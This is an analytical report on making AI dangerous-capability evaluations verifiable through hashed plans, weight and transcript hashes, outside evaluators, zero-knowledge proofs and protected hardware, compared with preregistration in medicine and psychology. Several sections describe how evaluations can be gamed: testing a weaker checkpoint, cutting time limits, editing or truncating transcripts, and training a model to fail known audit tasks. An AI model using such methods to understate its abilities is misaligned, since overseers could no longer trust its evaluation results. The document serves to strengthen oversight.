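But this rule doesn't expose unregistered bad results. A developer that wants people to believe a low score has to register the test first, but one that finds a dangerous ability in a private test isn't seeking credit for it, so the rule gives it no reason to disclose the result. The rule may even make things slightly worse. If the developer must open whatever it registers, it has a reason to register few evaluations, and only those it expects to go well.

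A regulator or standards body could require a set list of evaluations. If every developer above a certain size had to test whether its models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or act autonomously, readers could notice a missing evaluation without a commitment. No such list exists at present. Reuel and colleagues write that developers report inconsistent sets of evaluations, leaving gaps that are "extremely difficult to define". For instance, the Future of Life Institute's table has "None" for chemical and biological tests of DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek may not have run any, or may have run some without publishing the results. If the tests were compulsory, DeepSeek would be accountable for the gap in either case.

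The list can be a rule instead of a set of names. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, the rule for future models covered every mid-tier conversational model that four companies released after the registration and that appeared on OpenRouter, except small and special-purpose versions. Anyone could apply the rule and check that the researchers hadn't skipped a model with inconvenient results. A regulator could similarly require the full set of tests for every model a company offers to the public and every large model it uses internally.

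A developer's own safety framework could also serve as the list. Companies often revise these documents without fully describing the changes, so someone outside the company should keep a dated copy. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file with different text under the same web address or version number.

A required list of tests only sets a minimum. A developer can meet a requirement to "test for cyberattack ability" by giving the model ten minutes per task, which makes it likely to fail, so the list has to specify how thoroughly developers must try to elicit each ability as well as which abilities to test. Tests also go out of date, as OpenAI's did, and a regulator may take years to replace one. Engineers often discover a model's abilities by accident while using it for something else. A law could require developers to report any serious finding, whether or not it came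 from a planned evaluation, but enforcing it would take inspectors with access to the company's records or employees willing to report violations.

### When opening the plan would do harm

Some developers will miss the deadline and say that opening the plan would be dangerous, which may be true. A set of cyberattack tasks can contain working methods for breaking into real systems, and a set of biology tasks can show which steps matter in making a weapon. Publishing tasks can also spoil them, because published tasks end up in the training data of later models. A later model may then solve a task by remembering the answer, and nobody will know what its score means. This is a serious loss for an outside evaluator that spent months writing the tasks.

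A developer hiding a bad result could give the same reasons, so the registry should ask which part of the plan is dangerous before accepting or rejecting them. In the running example, the developer could reveal that it ran 100 cyberattack tasks with one attempt each, that the threshold was 50% and that the model scored 52%. None of this would teach anyone how to break into a server. A very high score might help criminals choose a model, but the developer would have to explain the stronger protections anyway. The developer has good reason to keep dangerous tasks closed, but their danger almost never justifies hiding the result or the fact that the evaluation took place.

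A developer who wants to reveal only the part of a plan that is safe to publish has to separate it from the rest before computing the hash. *ContextEcho* (2026), which tests how a model's persona drifts over long coding sessions, hashed 15 planning documents, then replaced the line naming the authors in six of them for anonymous review. The edited versions failed the hash check, while the originals still pass. A developer can avoid this by hashing the tasks separately and putting that hash in the public part of the plan, or by using a Merkle tree.

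The developer can partially open the commitment on the day of the report, which is enough to reveal a dropped evaluation. The public still can't see whether the closed tasks were any good, or whether they exist. To have this checked, the developer could open them to a trusted body, such as a government institute or an outside evaluator. The body would recompute the hash, read the tasks, and publish a signed statement of how many there were and whether they matched the description in the plan. It could also choose a few to rerun. The public then depends on the body's skill and independence, and each additional reader of a dangerous task might leak it.

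The developer can also promise to reveal the tasks later. This works fairly well for cyberattack tasks, since old attacks lose their value as companies fix the flaws in their software, but less well for biology tasks, because a method for making a pathogen doesn't expire. If tasks are secret only to keep them out of training data, the natural time to reveal them is when the evaluator retires them.

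The developer has to set the release schedule when it commits, and it shouldn't control the event that triggers the release. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) registered its plan with OSF in two parts and kept both closed until the paper was first posted. This is sensible for a low-stakes study, but a developer that promised to open its plan when it publishes its safety report could keep a bad result closed by never publishing the report. A calendar date is safer. The release could also wait until freely available models can do everything in the tasks, so that releasing the tasks adds little danger, but someone other than the developer would have to decide when that had happened.

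A developer can combine partial opening, review by the trusted body and delayed release of the tasks. On the day of the report, it would open the list of all twelve evaluations with their thresholds and scores, in time to affect the decision to release the model. The body would examine the closed tasks within a few weeks. The public would get the tasks on a date set before testing, which allows the fullest public check but comes too late to affect the release decision. If the tasks were still dangerous on that date, the developer would have to ask the body for an extension, and the registry would show the request, the reason and the new date.

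## Showing that the test run was the test planned

Suppose the developer has revealed its plan on time and listed a result for each of its twelve evaluations. The plan for the cyberattack test calls for 100 tasks, with one attempt per task and an hour per attempt. The report gives a score of 44%, below the 50% threshold. Readers can confirm what the developer planned, but not that it followed the plan.

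The plan's hash would match even if the 44% was not the result of the planned test. The developer might have tested a checkpoint from three weeks earlier that was worse at hacking than the model it released, or stopped each attempt after ten minutes. It might also have run the test as planned, got 52%, and edited eight transcripts so that the break-ins appeared to fail.

Someone could also use the wrong checkpoint or time limit by accident, by loading the wrong file or forgetting to remove the limit from an earlier trial.

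### From the plan to the report

To check the 44%, a reader has to trace it from the committed plan to the model, the record of the run, the scores and finally the report. The developer can identify the model by its weights, a very large file of numbers learned in training.

| Step | What a hash can fix | What still needs a witness |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to model | The exact file of weights | That the developer loaded this file for the test and later released the same model |
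| Model to run record | The transcripts, from the moment the developer hashes them | That this model produced them with the planned tools and computing, and that none are missing |
| Run record to scores | The scoring program | Any judgement that a person made |
| Scores to report | The list of scores | Nothing, once the developer opens the scores |

A hash can show that a file hasn't changed, but not that one file produced another. The run, in which the weights and the tasks produce the transcripts, is therefore the hardest step to check. Scoring is easier to check because anyone with the transcripts and the scoring program can recompute the scores. PRML has no standard link to the run, because the user types in the score.

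### Hashing the weights and the logs

Hashing the weights is quick even for a very large model. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 TB, and one processor core can hash around 2 GB a second, so the job takes about 17 minutes. If the final checkpoint doesn't exist when the developer commits to the plan, the developer can publish the hash of the weights as a second commitment just before the test.

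This hash identifies one exact file. Companies often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which produces a new file with a different hash and may change what the model can do. The hash also doesn't cover the system prompt or any filters around the model. While the weights are secret, only people the developer gives access to can recompute the hash.

The developer can hash each transcript together with the previous transcript's hash as soon as the attempt ends, and publish the result immediately. The developer then can't wait for the final score before deciding which transcripts to edit. The transcripts also give a rough check on the computing budget. If the plan allows 2 million tokens per task and an attempt ends after 20,000, the developer has to explain why.

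All this takes almost no work, but readers still have to trust that the developer loaded the committed weights and logged the test accurately. An auditor with access to the weights can check this afterwards by feeding a transcript back through the model to see whether the model would probably have written it. This takes much less computing than repeating the test, because a model can process a finished transcript faster than it can generate one. The check should reveal edited passages and transcripts from a sufficiently different checkpoint.

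The auditor may want to check most of the transcripts, because a developer can change a result from 52% to 49% by editing only three of the 100. A random sample of 20 transcripts has about a 49% chance of including at least one of the three, and a sample of 50 has about an 88% chance.

This check would miss two tricks. The developer could cut a transcript off just before the model succeeds, or repeat a task until the model fails and keep only the failure. Every word in the transcript would be genuine in both cases. The auditor therefore has to check why each attempt ended, and the plan has to fix the random seed for each attempt.

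### Committing to the model before seeing the tasks

*AgentShield Benchmark*, a project that compares products for protecting AI agents from attack, lets vendors test their own products. The vendor first publishes a hash of its model. The benchmark's authority then reveals a random seed that selects some of the 537 test cases, and the vendor runs those cases on its own computers. The results go into a signed bundle for verification.

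The first step stops a vendor from naming a different model later, but nothing in the four steps shows that the committed model produced the answers. A vendor could therefore commit to one model and run another, although the project claims that the first step prevents this. Of the seven products on the leaderboard, only the top one, AgentGuard, is marked as having used this protocol. It scored 98.4, compared with 87.6 for the runner-up. There's no evidence that its maker cheated, but the protocol doesn't rule it out.

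The protocol does get the order right, because the vendor commits to a model before learning which cases the model will face. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows why this order matters. In its main example, an insurance company saves money by denying claims, and an auditor wants proof that the company's model decides claims accurately. If the company sees the auditor's test cases first, it can train a model that gets those cases right and denies nearly everything else. It can then commit to this model, pass the audit and deploy the same model, as promised.

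In one experiment by Luck and colleagues, a model scored over 99% on the audit cases and under 30% on fresh cases from the same source. The company never switched models, so the commitment worked as designed. Luck and colleagues also examined nine published schemes for auditing secret models and found six at least partly vulnerable to this kind of attack. They propose using test data that is independent of both the model and its training data.

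A developer trying to game a dangerous capability evaluation would train its model to fail the 100 cyberattack tasks while leaving its other hacking skills alone. To prevent this, an outside evaluator first publishes a hash of its tasks, and the developer then publishes a hash of its weights. The evaluator reveals the tasks or starts the test only after both hashes are public, so it can't choose tasks to suit the model, and the developer can't train the model to suit the tasks.

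The evaluator has to keep all its tasks secret until then, because Luck and colleagues found that knowing a small fraction of the test data can be enough for the attack. AgentShield's random selection may therefore not help much. The project calls its benchmark open, and a vendor that can read all 537 cases in advance can prepare for all of them.

### Letting an outsider run the test

An outside evaluator that runs the test itself doesn't need the developer's logs. How much it can vouch for depends on where the model runs.

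In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator sends its tasks to the developer's servers and records the answers. It knows what it asked, how many attempts it made and how it scored them, but it can't tell which model answered or whether the developer limited the model's computing power. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) point out in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that ordinary customers have the same problem, because a company can quietly serve a cheaper model than the one they paid for. The developer can also read the tasks as they arrive.

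An evaluator with a copy of the weights can hash the file and control every setting. Developers are reluctant to allow this because a leak would give away a very expensive product. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading company's weights to keep its benchmark secret, though some evaluators get direct access for other kinds of test. The evaluator would also need a lot of hardware. Just holding 2 TB of weights takes 25 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 GB of memory each.

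A cheaper arrangement is for someone from the evaluator to watch the developer's engineers compute the hash of the weights and stay until the test has started. This mainly takes staff time, but the witness has to know the developer's systems well enough to notice if the engineers load a different file.

In every version, the public has to trust the evaluator. In September 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a document at the White House that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that outside evaluators face a power imbalance and possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access to future models has a reason to avoid awkward questions about the current one.

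### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the witness. Such a proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. In the version Balan and colleagues describe for AI models, the developer commits to its weights and supplies each answer with a proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

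The reader no longer has to trust the developer or an evaluator about which model gave the answers, but still has to trust the mathematics, the software and, in some schemes, whoever generated the public data that the proofs rely on.

The obstacle is cost, because proving a calculation takes far more computing than doing it. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so if a model with 100 billion parameters uses a million tokens on each of 100 tasks, the proofs have to cover about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. If proving them took 1,000 times as much computing as running them, a test that cost $2,000 to run would cost $2 million to prove. The developer could reduce the cost by proving only a random sample of the attempts, chosen after it has committed to all the transcripts. Balan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet built a fully verifiable pipeline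 from training data to a model's answers.

Cyberattack tests have a further gap because the model sends commands to a target server and reads the replies, which a proof about the model takes as given. A developer could break the server so that no attack would work and still prove that the committed model produced every command in the transcript.

### Protected hardware

Some processors can run programs in an enclave, a sealed area whose contents the computer's owner can't read or alter. Trask and colleagues explain how an outsider can find out what is running inside:

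1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates so that anyone can recognise a genuine chip's signature.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The chip signs the resulting hashes in a report called an attestation.
3. The outsider sends a fresh random string, which the attestation has to include, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
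4. The outsider compares the hashes with those of software that they have inspected, or that someone they trust has inspected. They send in their data only if all the hashes match.

The developer supplies the weights, the evaluator supplies the tasks, and both approve the code before the enclave runs it. The attestation shows that the approved software ran, which leaves much less for a witness to watch.

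An attestation doesn't show that the software is any good. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, 2026) uses protected hardware to prove that an AI agent's answers went through a guardrail, a program that screens for unsafe behaviour. A dishonest developer could still get past the guardrail and show customers a valid proof that it had run. Likewise, an enclave could correctly attest to a cyberattack test whose ten-minute limit was too short to show what the model could do.

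Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. They also have to assume that the manufacturer and the company operating the computers won't work together to break the protection.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, though they take this figure from a 2023 Nvidia blog post about its own chips. The size of the model is a bigger problem. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, describes tests of protected hardware with Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters, while Trask and colleagues say that leading models are growing beyond trillions. Models that large need many protected machines working together, which Trask and colleagues leave to future work.

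### The double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists four partners: the Singapore AI Safety Institute; OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software; MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks; and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

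The partners ran two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI used unreleased prompts that no model had ever processed. They came from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and covered subjects including cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical and biological weapons. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses. In a 2024 trial of the method, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

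The partners' joint paper, by Trask and colleagues, describes how the system works but gives no scores for either evaluation. Its main result is that the method worked with one organisation's secret model and another's secret prompts. It also repeats an observation from the 2024 trial that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than the extra computing.

In the announcement, Isaac and colleagues state flatly that Google can't see the prompts. Trask and colleagues are more cautious in the paper. They admit that some of Google's code for running the model was too hard to replace with open-source parts, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that it matches the published source, because each build requires private signing keys. The partners relied on Google's own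 services to sign and verify the attestation.

Google therefore made the model, operated the computers and helped vouch for the enclave. Nothing suggests that it abused this position, and the prompts were still much harder for Google to see than if they had been sent to its ordinary servers. A stricter test would run on another company's cloud and have an independent service verify the attestation.

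Trask and colleagues don't mention committing to an evaluation plan. Both sides approved the code, but AVERI's staff judged the responses afterwards, outside the enclave. The paper doesn't say whether they had fixed their scoring rules or a threshold beforehand. It gives the benchmark's version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. This may be a slip, or the prompts and the scoring criteria may come from different versions. A committed plan would have shown which. The paper also doesn't mention a published hash of the weights, so outsiders can't check whether the model in the enclave is the one Google offers the public.

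A future evaluation could add these links with little extra work. The enclave's software could hash the weights as it loads them and the transcripts as the model writes them, then sign both hashes together with the plan's hash and the scores. A cyberattack test would be considerably harder to set up than one that only sends prompts and collects responses, because the target servers would also have to run inside the enclave or in connected enclaves.

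The party that hosts the enclave can still switch it off partway through a test. If the developer is the host and can see the scores as they come in, it could stop a test that is going badly and start another, so the registry should record the start of every test.

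## What preregistration has achieved in medicine and the social sciences

The AI projects that hash their plans are too few and too recent to show whether hashing changes what people report. Medical researchers have registered trials for more than twenty years, and psychologists have preregistered studies since about 2012, which is long enough to measure the effects.

Most preregistered plans in medicine are in public registries. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov and required researchers to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. Since 2005, an international group of leading medical journals has refused to consider unregistered trials. A registry entry has a date and lists the outcomes the researchers will measure, such as deaths or blood pressure. The primary outcome is the one they will use to judge whether the treatment works.

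Naming the primary outcome in advance matters because a trial usually measures many outcomes. A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit on any given outcome. If a trial measures 12 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one shows such a benefit is 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26%. Researchers who can choose the primary outcome after seeing the data can present that chance result as the one they were looking for.

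### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers registered all of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

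Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome at the end, they could have claimed success in almost half of the 25, which is not far below the earlier rate.

But other things also changed around 2000. The NHLBI became more involved in designing the trials, and Kaplan and Irvin couldn't rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. They also checked whether later trials compared new drugs with tougher alternatives, and found that about the same share used a placebo (60% before, 64% after). They say their study can't show that registration caused the change.

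Earlier trials also relied more on bodily measurements, such as blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to improve than survival. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials relied on such measurements, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. This difference doesn't explain the drop, because the share of trials finding a benefit also fell among those that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

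The timing of registration is a bigger problem. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding in 1996 or earlier, before the law that created the registry. Their researchers registered them before publishing but years after starting. They may have already fixed the primary outcome in an internal document, in which case registering it changed little. Registration and the stricter reporting that came with it probably explain some of the drop from 57% to 8%, but nobody can say how much.

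Other comparisons in medicine have had mixed results. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) cites one that found no difference between registered and unregistered trials, and two in which unregistered trials reported larger effects.

### Plans that somebody reviews

Psychology researchers usually preregister a study by posting the plan in a public repository, without review. With a registered report, reviewers approve the plan first, and the journal then promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researcher follows the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), more than 300 journals offer this format, and later changes to the plan must be minor and have the editor's approval.

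Registered reports contain far fewer positive results than ordinary papers. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each paper. The data supported it in 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary papers.

The two groups came mostly from different journals, and the first hypothesis in a paper may not be typical of the rest. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) addressed both problems by matching each of 170 registered reports to two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, and counting every hypothesis. Support for hypotheses was still almost twice as common in the ordinary papers, depending on the statistic. O'Mahony notes that researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, or that unusually careful researchers may prefer the format. The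 people classifying the papers also knew which kind they were reading.

Registered reports also change researchers' incentives, because once a journal has accepted the plan, a researcher no longer needs a positive result to get published. According to *Editorial Perspective* (2023), editors at *Cortex*, the first journal to offer registered reports, reject about 90% of ordinary papers, but only 10% of registered reports at the planning stage and none after that. An AI developer that commits to an evaluation plan may still need a good score to release its model.

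Ordinary preregistration is therefore a closer match to a hashed plan, but the evidence for it is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, leaving out registered reports. Results were positive in 69% of cases in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116, and their researchers more often calculated in advance how many participants they needed.

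Larger samples make real effects easier to detect, which could have hidden a drop in false ones, but adjusting for sample size made no difference. The counting method may still have hidden such a drop. For papers that weren't preregistered, van den Akker and colleagues counted nearly every result in the results section, not just the main one, which researchers probably have the most reason to skew.

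Wiseman and Watt studied a registry that does review plans. It covers research on psychic abilities such as seeing the future, an unusually good subject for testing preregistration because every positive result is false if the abilities don't exist. The registry's managers have asked for revisions to almost every plan, and researchers can't change or withdraw a plan once testing starts. The preregistered experiments supported 16 of 100 hypotheses, compared with 95 of 204 (46.6%) for experiments published in the same journals without preregistration.

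Part of this gap probably comes from unpublished results. Researchers can post a failed experiment to the registry without publishing it, while the comparison group contains only published papers. Watt also helped found the registry. And 16% is well above the 5% or so that chance would produce, so either the registered experiments had other faults or precognition is real.

The table shows these results alongside two other comparisons that van den Akker and colleagues describe, one by Schäfer and Schwarz and one by Toth and colleagues. Both included a mix of registered reports and ordinary preregistered studies.

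| Comparison | Positive results, preregistered | Positive results, not preregistered | Did anyone review the plans first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | 44% | 96% | Yes, journal reviewers |
| Wiseman and Watt | 16% | 46.6% | Yes, the registry's managers |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% | Some plans |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% | Some plans |
| van den Akker and colleagues | 69% | 68% | Generally not |

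These studies counted results differently, so percentages in different rows aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap is largest where somebody reviewed every plan, and it disappears where review was rare or absent.

Economists have found that a plan's level of detail matters too. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook, Hartley and Heyes, 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. When researchers search for significant results, too many statistics land just past the threshold for significance. Preregistered trials showed this pattern about as much as other trials. Trials with a complete analysis plan, which states how the researchers will process the data and run the tests, showed it less. A developer that hashes a one-page plan naming its benchmarks and thresholds is closer to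 a trial that was preregistered without a complete analysis plan.

### Switched outcomes in leading journals

In autumn 2015, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks (*COMPare*, 2019). They compared the outcomes reported in each paper with those planned before the trial began. They counted a changed outcome as correct if the trial's researchers disclosed the change.

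Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that the researchers hadn't disclosed. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes that weren't labeled as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

Many of these faults may have been harmless. Papers for only 13 trials left out a planned primary outcome or demoted it to a secondary one, and Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether any change affected a paper's conclusions. An earlier review they summarise suggests that some changes matter. In eight studies that looked at the direction of the changes, switching favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials.

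Goldacre and colleagues then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received, while *The Lancet* published 16 of its 20 after an average delay of 150 days. Only one trial, in the *BMJ*, received a formal correction to its outcome reporting.

The editors had some reasonable objections. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued that nobody can design a trial perfectly at the outset, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". But all five journals were listed as endorsing reporting guidelines that allow researchers to change outcomes if they disclose the change. Editors also complained that registry entries were often vague or out of date, and one trial did have three different sets of outcomes across two registries and a protocol (the full plan for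 running a trial).

The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that interested readers could compare the papers with the plans for themselves. Goldacre and colleagues found that the comparison took one to seven hours per trial. They had hoped to continue after the six weeks but stopped because of the workload and the rejected letters.

### How many of these failures a hash would prevent

*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) did a similar check on the first 23 papers to receive a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, between February 2015 and November 2017. Researchers earned the badge by declaring that they had posted a plan, and nobody at the journal reviewed the plan.

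The 23 papers had 38 plans. Claesen and colleagues couldn't tell which document was the final version of four plans, and another seven plans left out basic details such as the statistical analysis or the sample size. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 each had at least one deviation that the researchers did not fully disclose, most often in the analysis or the rules for excluding participants.

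Some deviations were trivial. In one study the researchers had planned to test 80 children and tested 81 by mistake, which they duly reported. Others could matter more, such as the 12 studies with undisclosed changes to the exclusion rules. (Claesen and colleagues gave researchers the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague, so a plan that said little was easier to follow.)

Three of the 38 plans led to a study with no undisclosed deviations, and the other 35 had some kind of problem. By a rough estimate, a published hash could have solved at most four of these problems, or about 11%, by identifying the final version of plans where that was unclear. It would not have helped with the seven plans that lacked detail or the 24 that researchers departed from without fully saying so.

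The share would be lower still in Goldacre and colleagues' study. They found the switched outcomes because they could already see dated plans, including old versions of registry entries. A hash might have settled which of the three sets of outcomes was the real one in the muddled trial, but the main problem was that researchers reported outcomes other than the ones they had planned, and journals let them.

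### Earlier attempts to hash trial plans

Benjamin Carlisle proposed hashing trial protocols in a 2014 blog post. A researcher computes the SHA-256 hash of the protocol, uses it to generate a Bitcoin address, and sends a tiny payment there. Anyone who later gets the protocol can generate the same address and see the date of the payment in the blockchain. In 2016, Greg Irving and John Holden demonstrated the method on the protocol of a trial with known outcome switching in *How blockchain-timestamped protocols could improve the trustworthiness of medical science*.

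Critics complained that the paper followed Carlisle's post too closely. Irving and Holden revised it, then retracted it in 2017 after another expert found problems with the methodology. Their example also shows the limits of the idea, because other people had already caught the switching by comparing the trial's paper with its plan, and they hadn't needed a better timestamp to do so.

*Towards Reliable and Transparent Vaccine Phase III Trials with Smart Contracts* (Sendin and Miani, 2021) proposes a different use of hashes, in which the vaccine's developer commits to the contents of every dose, vaccine or placebo, with a separate nonce for each. Neither the clinic nor the patient can tell which it is. When a set number of patients have fallen ill, the developer opens the commitments for those patients who received the placebo. A program on a blockchain counts the other sick patients as vaccinated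 and calculates how well the vaccine works.

Leaving a commitment closed therefore counts against the developer. Suppose 164 people fall ill in a trial with two groups of equal size, 120 after the placebo and 44 after the vaccine, which means the vaccine prevents about 63% of cases. If the developer fails to open ten of the placebo commitments, the program counts them as vaccine cases. The totals become 110 and 54, and the figure drops to 51%.

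A dangerous capability evaluation could use the same rule. If a developer committed to 100 transcripts and opened only 90, readers would count the missing ten as successful attacks. A developer whose model succeeded in 44 attacks would have to open the transcripts of all 56 failures to score 44%. If it withheld ten of them, its score would rise to 54%, above the threshold. The rule can't guarantee that the transcripts are genuine, but it removes the incentive to withhold those that show successful attacks.

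### How AI evaluations differ from trials

A large heart trial takes years, involves thousands of patients and needs approval from an ethics board, so its sponsor can hardly run it five times in secret and publish the best result. An AI developer could do that with an evaluation. Medical researchers switched outcomes even when they had only one set of data to search, so a hashed plan that does nothing about private runs is likely to achieve less than trial registration has.

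Psychology is closer to AI in this respect. Yuki Yamada's *How to Crack Pre-registration* (2018) describes ways to cheat preregistration, including registering a study after finishing it and registering many studies but reporting only those that worked. Both are even easier for an AI developer, which can run tests without recruiting volunteers.

Misleading results are also easier to catch when a test is easy to repeat. Nobody could have repeated the 67 trials that Goldacre and colleagues checked, but an outside evaluator with access to a model can repeat an evaluation in days. If the developer reports 44% and the evaluator, using the committed settings, gets 58% on 100 fresh tasks of the same kind, a difference that large would occur by chance only about one time in 20. Hashed plans should be more useful where an outsider can run the test again, an advantage medical registries have never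 had.

Trials and AI evaluations also differ in how much outsiders can see. Most trial plans can be public from the start, so patients, rival researchers and journals can read them while there is still time to object. When a plan is hashed, only people shown it in confidence can do the review that seems to make preregistration work in psychology. Outsiders can't check for deviations until the plan is revealed, and the developer may have released the model by then.

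Even in medicine, protocols are not always public. Goldacre and colleagues could find a public protocol from before the trial for only 29 of the 67 trials. According to one paper, the protocol was available on request, but when they asked for it, the company behind the trial replied that it was confidential. The journal later corrected the statement. In April 2016 it also began requiring researchers to submit protocols for publication alongside all future trials. If the company had published a hash of its protocol, outsiders still could not have read the protocol, but they could have checked it against the hash if the company ever released it.

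The most important difference between drug trials and AI evaluations is what the people running them want to find. The sponsor of a drug trial usually hopes for a positive result. Missed doses and faulty measurements make a real benefit harder to detect, so the sponsor has its own reasons to run the trial well, and registration only has to stop it from choosing among outcomes. An AI developer that wants a low score benefits from weak testing. Registration in medicine was not designed to prevent weak testing, so its record is little evidence of whether a committed plan would.

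The nearest medical equivalent is a trial meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. Here too, sloppy work helps the sponsor, because it makes the two drugs look alike. Regulators therefore want evidence that the trial could have detected a difference. An evaluation plan could include a similar check by committing the developer to test an older model with the same tools and time limit as the new one. If outside evaluators have found that the older model solves about 30% of the cyberattack tasks, but it solves only 10% in the developer's test, the setup is too weak, and a low score for the new model is little evidence that it lacks the ability.

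Because the motives differ, success would also look different. In medicine and psychology, a fall in positive results suggests that preregistration is working. If hashed plans curb selective reporting of dangerous capabilities, reported scores should rise and more models should cross the danger thresholds. Researchers could test this by comparing evaluations of similar models with and without committed plans. If the scores are the same, either developers were already reporting fairly or the commitments aren't preventing selective reporting.

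### Who would do the checking

Medical journals made researchers register trials by refusing to publish unregistered ones, but the five journals that Goldacre and colleagues studied rarely used this power to make papers match the plans. AI developers publish their own safety reports, so no editor can reject them. Unless a regulator, a customer or an outside evaluator compares each report with the opened plan, hashed plans will probably turn out like the preregistration badges in *Psychological Science*, where the plans were genuine but many deviations from them went undisclosed.

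The checking should be manageable. Only a few companies release leading AI models, and at one to seven hours per evaluation, comparing a report on twelve evaluations with its plan would take 12 to 84 hours, or at most about two weeks' work for one person. Checking the transcripts would take much longer. The developer could shorten the work by listing its deviations from the plan. Goldacre and colleagues suggest the same for journals, which can ask authors to explain a discrepancy, while outsiders have to prove it.

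Software could do some of the comparison. *ERC-8412*, a draft Ethereum standard on payment for AI agents' work, starts from the observation that medical registries store plans without comparing them with the papers. Before the work begins, the customer commits to a list of requirements and marks some as compulsory. Afterwards, a verifier records whether the work met each requirement, and the program rejects an overall verdict of "satisfied" if any compulsory one is unmet.

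An evaluation report could work the same way. The plan would list the number of tasks, the attempts per task, the time limit and the other settings, and the report would have to give the actual value of each. If the plan listed 100 tasks and the report gave 95, software would flag the difference and would not label the evaluation as completed to plan until the developer explained it. This would catch the kind of discrepancy that took Goldacre and colleagues hours to find. Someone would still have to judge the explanation and notice if the reported values were false.

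## Whether a hash adds anything to a plan filed in confidence

Cüneyt Öztürk writes on Manifund that the best objection he has heard to PRML, his format for hashed test criteria, came from an assurance firm, which assesses other companies' systems. The firm told him its managed assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing. Öztürk concedes that the need for another layer of checking may be narrower than he thinks.

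In the running example, the developer could give such a firm its plan for all twelve evaluations before testing. If the developer later moved the cyberattack threshold from 50% to 55%, the firm would notice and could report it. The public would have to trust that the firm had kept the original plan, compared it with the results and reported any changes.

### Four ways to file a plan

A developer can publish its plan, put it in a repository under embargo, file it with an auditor or regulator, or publish only a hash of it.

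| | Public plan | Embargoed plan | Plan lodged with an auditor or regulator | Public hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy before the tests | None | The repository's staff may be able to read it | The auditor's or regulator's staff can read it | Complete, if the developer adds a nonce |
| Whom outsiders must trust about the plan's date and contents | Whoever archives the plan | The repository | The auditor or regulator | Whoever timestamps the hash |
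| Chance of useful feedback | High | Low | High, but from few people | None |
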